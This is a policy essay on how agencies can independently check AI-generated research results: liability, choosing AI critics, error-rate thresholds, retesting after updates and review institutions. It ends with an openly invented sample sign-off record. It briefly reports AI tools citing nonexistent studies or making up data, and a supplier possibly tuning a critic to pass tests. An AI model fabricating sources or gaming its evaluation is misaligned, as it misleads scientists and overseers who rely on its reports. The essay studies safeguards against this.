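An agency controls more of the causes of a mistake, since it buys the tools, sets the workload and decides whether to act on a result. But people harmed by its mistakes may have no legal claim against it. In 1980 a storm that the National Weather Service had failed to forecast killed several fishermen off Massachusetts. A wind sensor on one of the government's buoys was out of order at the time. The families won $1.25 million at trial, but a federal appeals court overturned the award in *Brown v. United States*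 (1986) because the law protects the government's discretionary choices, including how it maintains its buoys. Holding an agency accountable therefore usually means getting a correction and an explanation, which is easier when the record names an official.

The argument for holding the supplier responsible gained some support in June 2026, when a German court ruled that Google is liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. A supplier can also fix a fault for every customer at once, which a laboratory cannot. But a court might well treat a research agent differently, because Google publishes its search summaries itself, whereas a laboratory chooses the data, instructs the agent and decides what to publish. Suppliers that faced this liability would probably charge more, or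 forbid the riskiest uses in their contracts.

Making each party answer for what it controls seems most workable. The scientist answers for the claim, including whether anyone opened the data file. The agency answers for acting on the claim and for giving the scientist enough time to check it. The supplier answers for what it said about the model, such as which version ran and how often that version makes up data in tests. An agency can write the supplier's responsibility into a contract without waiting for a court ruling.

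### Whether the generator's supplier may also supply the checker

In December 2025 the Energy Department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including leading AI companies, according to *Science* (Kratsios, 2026), the White House science office director's plan for federal research. The same month, Google DeepMind said it would give scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its AI tools, starting with AI co-scientist. The announcement doesn't show how many laboratories rely on the system.

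When a scientist gives AI co-scientist a research goal, one agent proposes hypotheses. A second agent reviews them as a peer reviewer would, a third ranks them through simulated debates, and others refine the best ones. Google built all of these agents on its Gemini models. This internal review can filter out poor ideas with little effort, but a laboratory that treated it as an independent check would be relying on one company for both the result and its evaluation.

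Using a single supplier has practical advantages. The laboratory needs only one contract and one security approval, its data stay in one place, and the supplier knows its model's weaknesses better than anyone. However, a critic may favour work from the model it is built on, and a supplier that finds serious faults in its own product makes that product harder to sell.

Buying the critic from another company removes the financial conflict but requires a second contract and a second security approval. The two companies' models may still make the same mistakes, because errors are correlated even across companies. The second supplier may also be one of the 24 partners and have its own reasons to want the programme to look successful. Some laboratories could instead run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, which would avoid both problems with suppliers but require staff to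 maintain it.

Changing checkers is easier if the records don't depend on one company's software. In a response to a federal request for comments, the research institute Data & Society (2025) warned that AI could lock researchers into proprietary platforms. It asked the government to fund standards for auditing data and recording where the data came from.

It also matters who picks the checker. The Federation of American Scientists has published a proposal for a clearinghouse that would assign auditors to AI audits neutrally. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this could help. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For a random group of factories, Esther Duflo and colleagues instead assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely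 to pass a factory falsely and that the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, the effect of assignment alone is unknown.

A sensible minimum standard would let a laboratory use the supplier's own critic as a first filter, but not as the only AI check on a result that people will act on.

### Work that outside reviewers can't see

For classified research, the independent reviewer is usually someone from a different institution who has a security clearance. The weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore have long reviewed each other's work on nuclear weapons, and these reviews have mattered more since the United States stopped test explosions in 1992. The drawback is that the pool of reviewers is small and they often know one another.

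Shared AI tools could weaken independent review between laboratories. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers from all three US weapons laboratories. If two laboratories ask the same model the same question, their agreement is weaker evidence than it was when each used its own methods. The reviewing laboratory should therefore use a different model or none.

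Unpublished work needs secrecy only for a time, so its owner can show it to outsiders under a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic did something similar when it shared its lattice results with several cryptographers two weeks before publication. Reviewers may be unable to warn anyone during the secret period, but agreeing on a publication date in advance limits how long that lasts. The owner also decides whom to invite, which letting someone else choose the reviewers would fix.

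Urgent work leaves little time for checks. In *Is Australian science ready for AI?* (2025), the Australian Academy of Science expected AI to speed up literature searches and summaries for governments that need advice quickly. At the time, nobody had developed guidelines for using AI in science advice. The academy wanted human experts to stay involved because they could weigh evidence better than AI tools could. Better models may have weakened that argument. The academy was also concerned that an AI summary may miss the latest results, however good the model, because much Australian research sits behind journal paywalls.

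The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can give temporary permission on weaker evidence in urgent cases. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients in March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation that June, after better evidence suggested that the drug was unlikely to work. An agency could likewise accept an urgent AI-generated result temporarily, with a named owner, an expiry date and a full check already under way. The drawback is that some people will act on results that later turn out to be wrong.

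### Setting an acceptable error rate

The supplier, the agency or a national standards body could set the error rate that a critic must meet. A supplier can test its critic most cheaply, but it can also choose a test that makes the critic look good. A national benchmark would let agencies compare products. In *What Does it Take to Deliver a New Golden Age?*, an article for FAS, Robertson and Young (2026) want benchmarks and evaluation standards for AI in science. But suppliers may train on a public benchmark, and its papers may not resemble a particular agency's work. An agency's own test fits its work best but takes the most expert time.

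No single figure suits every use. Let *p* be the share of an agent's claims that are wrong, *r* the critic's recall and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Among the claims it does not flag, the share that are wrong is

*p*(1 − *r*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

Suppose an agency will tolerate errors in 1% of the claims it accepts, and its critic wrongly rejects 15% of correct claims (*f*). If 10% of the agent's claims are wrong, the critic must catch about 92% of the wrong ones. The best critics in the tests with planted errors caught about 71%. If only 2% of the agent's claims are wrong, catching 58% of them is enough. Whether a critic is adequate can therefore depend on the agent it checks, so a new version of either one is a good reason to repeat the calculation.

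The agency that will act on the results should choose the tolerable share, because it knows the consequences of a mistake. Someone without a stake in the critic should then measure *r* and *f*.

### Retesting after an update

Small tests can easily miss a decline. Suppose an update lowers a critic's recall from 70% to 60%. Testing each version on a separate set of 100 planted errors gives only about a one-in-three chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 350 errors per version, or fewer if both versions are tested on the same errors.

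Planting 350 errors at four per paper takes about 90 papers. Running a critic on them might cost less than $100, judging by AAAI's system. Most of the expense is paying experts to plant realistic errors and check the answers. The agency or an outside tester should keep the papers secret, or the supplier could tune the critic's next version to pass the test.

US medical device regulation offers a way to handle frequent updates. The manufacturer of a device that contains AI can give the FDA a plan listing the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what results would be acceptable. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A research agency could write similar terms into its contracts, requiring the supplier to announce each update and keep the old version running until the new one passes the agency's test. Keeping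 the old version available would also let the agency repeat earlier checks, but the supplier would presumably pass on the cost.

### When an agency gains from speed

The Energy Department leads the Genesis Mission, and it runs or funds the laboratories that would check many of the results. Slow validation makes the mission's productivity target harder to meet, but a false result may not be discovered until the officials who approved it have left their jobs.

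The Energy Department's history includes a similar conflict. For two decades the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it could not do both well, and in 1974 Congress abolished it. Regulation went to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and much of the old commission's other work eventually passed to the Energy Department.

A separate checker can still face pressure to hurry. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The FDA has had deadlines for drug reviews since the 1990s. Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. The FDA disputed the analysis. If the finding is right, an independent agency needs protection from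 deadline pressure as well as from applicants.

The cheapest option for independently validating AI-generated results is an office inside the agency, with its own budget and a head who does not report to the research programme. Its staff would understand the work, but the agency's director would still want the programme to succeed. Another agency would be more independent, although NIST, the obvious candidate, is a partner in the Genesis Mission. Outside laboratories are the most independent but take the longest to arrange. Whichever option it chooses, an agency could reduce the conflict of interest by judging the programme on how many of its results another team has confirmed, instead of how many papers it publishes.

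### The White House plan for research funding

The White House published the Kratsios plan on 21 July 2026. *OSTP Director Releases Landmark Report and Recommendations for Renewing American Scientific Discovery* (2026) urges funders to look "beyond slow consensus peer review". The phrase refers to the panels that choose which research to fund, not to journals' review of finished papers. The proposal would therefore not directly remove a check on AI-generated results, but it would change who is accountable for choosing the research.

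Kratsios argues that panels are unreliable. Reviewers of the same NIH proposal often contradict one another, and when an agency can fund only one proposal in ten, chance has a large effect. Panels also tend to choose the least divisive ideas. They serve as a "convenient liability shield" because officials can attribute a decision to the scientific community, and no individual has to answer for it.

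One of the plan's alternatives is the "golden ticket", which lets a single reviewer champion a proposal that colleagues would reject. Others are small grants decided in under a month and grants that support a researcher for five years or more. As evidence for long grants, Kratsios cites the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, whose researchers produced high-impact papers at nearly twice the rate of similarly accomplished scientists with federal funding. Money may explain part of the difference, because the institute gives each researcher roughly $10 million over seven years, while a standard NIH grant is about $250,000 a year.

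Robertson and Young call the plan "a serious reimagining" of how science works. They want a dedicated agency to test new ways of making grants, so that a failed experiment wouldn't disrupt another agency's main work. City Journal is also sympathetic, pointing out that red tape has grown while the basic grant system has changed little in 76 years.

The critics object more to who would control the money than to golden tickets. In *OSTP Vision for Science is a ‘Golden Age’ for Corporations* (Donovan, 2026), a former White House science official argues that the plan justifies moving funds from universities to politically favoured projects and large AI companies. Donovan writes that the Energy Department is paying for the Genesis Mission out of its existing science programmes, and scientists say they must now justify every project in terms of the mission. In a later article, *What’s Really Behind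 the Science Slowdown the White House Wants to Fix?* (Donovan, 2026), he calls the evidence that science is slowing down "relatively weak".

Two other developments lend the critics some support. In May the White House budget office proposed rules that would give political appointees the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say on research*). The administration has also proposed cuts to research, which Ars Technica's *White House report says Trump can usher in a "new golden age"* (2026) contrasts with the plan's ambitions. Kratsios himself told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*).

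The budget memo attached to the plan is milder than the press release. It tells agencies to "supplement" panels, which it says excel at advancing established lines of research. But when budgets are shrinking, money for a new kind of grant has to come from other spending. Agencies with research budgets of at least $3 billion had 90 days to submit their own plans, according to IANS's *White House unveils science funding overhaul* (2026). Their choices will show whether the new methods add to panels or replace them.

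Kratsios has a point about accountability, since a reviewer who uses a golden ticket can't blame a committee for the decision. That advantage disappears if an appointee without relevant expertise can overrule the reviewer. A reviewer who champions a project also has a stake in its success, so someone else should check its results.

Kratsios warns that false findings will multiply as AI makes plausible results easier to produce than to verify, and he calls for "a verifier equal in rigor and scale" to the Genesis Mission. Under the plan, AI agents would do much of the checking by rerunning the analyses behind papers. The government would set standards for the files that researchers submit and pay prizes to people who replicate or disprove influential papers. The prizes may do more for independence than the reruns, because they would reward outsiders for finding mistakes that an agency has little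 incentive to look for.

### Other proposals, and what drug review can teach

The Aspen Institute's October policy playbook, *Building the Future of Science* (2026), addresses similar problems. Its editors held discussions over the summer on research infrastructure, data governance and trust in science. Participants debated how researchers can preserve provenance, reproducibility and accountability as AI systems change, and how to keep AI from weakening the human skills that future discoveries need.

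The playbook's editors used a modest form of separate checking themselves. They asked reviewers who had not joined the original discussions whether each draft recommendation gave responsibility to the right people and whether institutions could realistically carry it out. The discussions and reviews involved 47 people. The editors also disclosed that Google Gemini had turned their outlines into prose, which they then revised substantially. They did not report which version they used or how often it makes mistakes.

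A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States runs the clinical trials, then sends the FDA the results and data on individual patients. The agency's own doctors and statisticians reanalyse the data, and its inspectors can visit the trial sites. The company pays a fee of more than $4 million for a typical application, but it doesn't choose the reviewers and can't sell the drug until the agency approves it.

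Several parts of this system would suit AI-generated results. Companies must give reviewers the underlying data to get approval. They often agree with the FDA before a trial on what would count as success, which makes it harder to change the criteria later. The fee shows that the party under review can pay for the check without controlling it, as the auditors' fixed fees did in Gujarat.

The comparison with FDA drug approval fails on scale, because the FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, each after many months of review by a team, and AI agents can produce 50 results in a day. A regulator can also stop a drug at a clear moment of release, whereas a scientific claim starts to spread as soon as someone posts it. Finally, FDA reviewers judge another organisation's product, while a government laboratory would often be asking its own parent agency for approval.

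Drug reviewers now also face the question of who checks their work. In 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, and some employees told CNN that it had cited studies that did not exist.

Full review of this kind therefore makes sense only for the few AI-generated results on which an agency will base a rule, a safety decision or a large purchase. For the rest, a shorter record of who checked what would still let others find the weak points.

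### A sample sign-off record

The record below is for the imaginary battery coating from Lawrence Berkeley, and all its details are invented. A real record would have names instead of job titles.

- Claim: the coating makes lithium battery cells less likely to catch fire when a nail punctures them.
- Source: a research agent from supplier A, with the exact version and dates. It made 212 runs, of which 31 failed or stopped early.
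- Approved for: further testing. Not approved for: rules on shipping batteries.
- Who answers for it: the head of the battery group for the claim, and the laboratory's deputy director for its release.
- Reopen if: another team can't repeat the puncture test, or a new test puts the AI critic's recall below 60%.

| What | Who checked it | Tool | Known error rate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run logs and original data | Data manager from another division | Log storage that the agent can't edit | Not measured | Complete, except for one missing seed |
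| 84 reported numbers | Engineer from another group | Program that compares run, metric and value | Missed 3 of 60 planted mismatches | One number came from the wrong run; corrected |
| 41 references | Librarian | Database search, then reading the cited passages | Search missed none of 50 invented references; reading not measured | All exist; two did not support the text and were removed |
| Method and conclusions | AI critic from supplier B | Exact version, last tested in October 2026 | Found 231 of 350 planted errors (66%); 47 of 90 flags were real | 12 possible faults |
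| The 12 possible faults, and the main conclusion | Battery chemist at another laboratory, who wrote down a judgment before seeing the critic's report | None | Not measured | Five faults confirmed and fixed; "prevents fires" changed to "makes fires less likely" |
| The coating itself | Separate test laboratory | Puncture test on 40 coated and 40 uncoated cells | With this sample, the true fire rate for coated cells could be as high as 17% | 2 coated and 29 uncoated cells caught fire |
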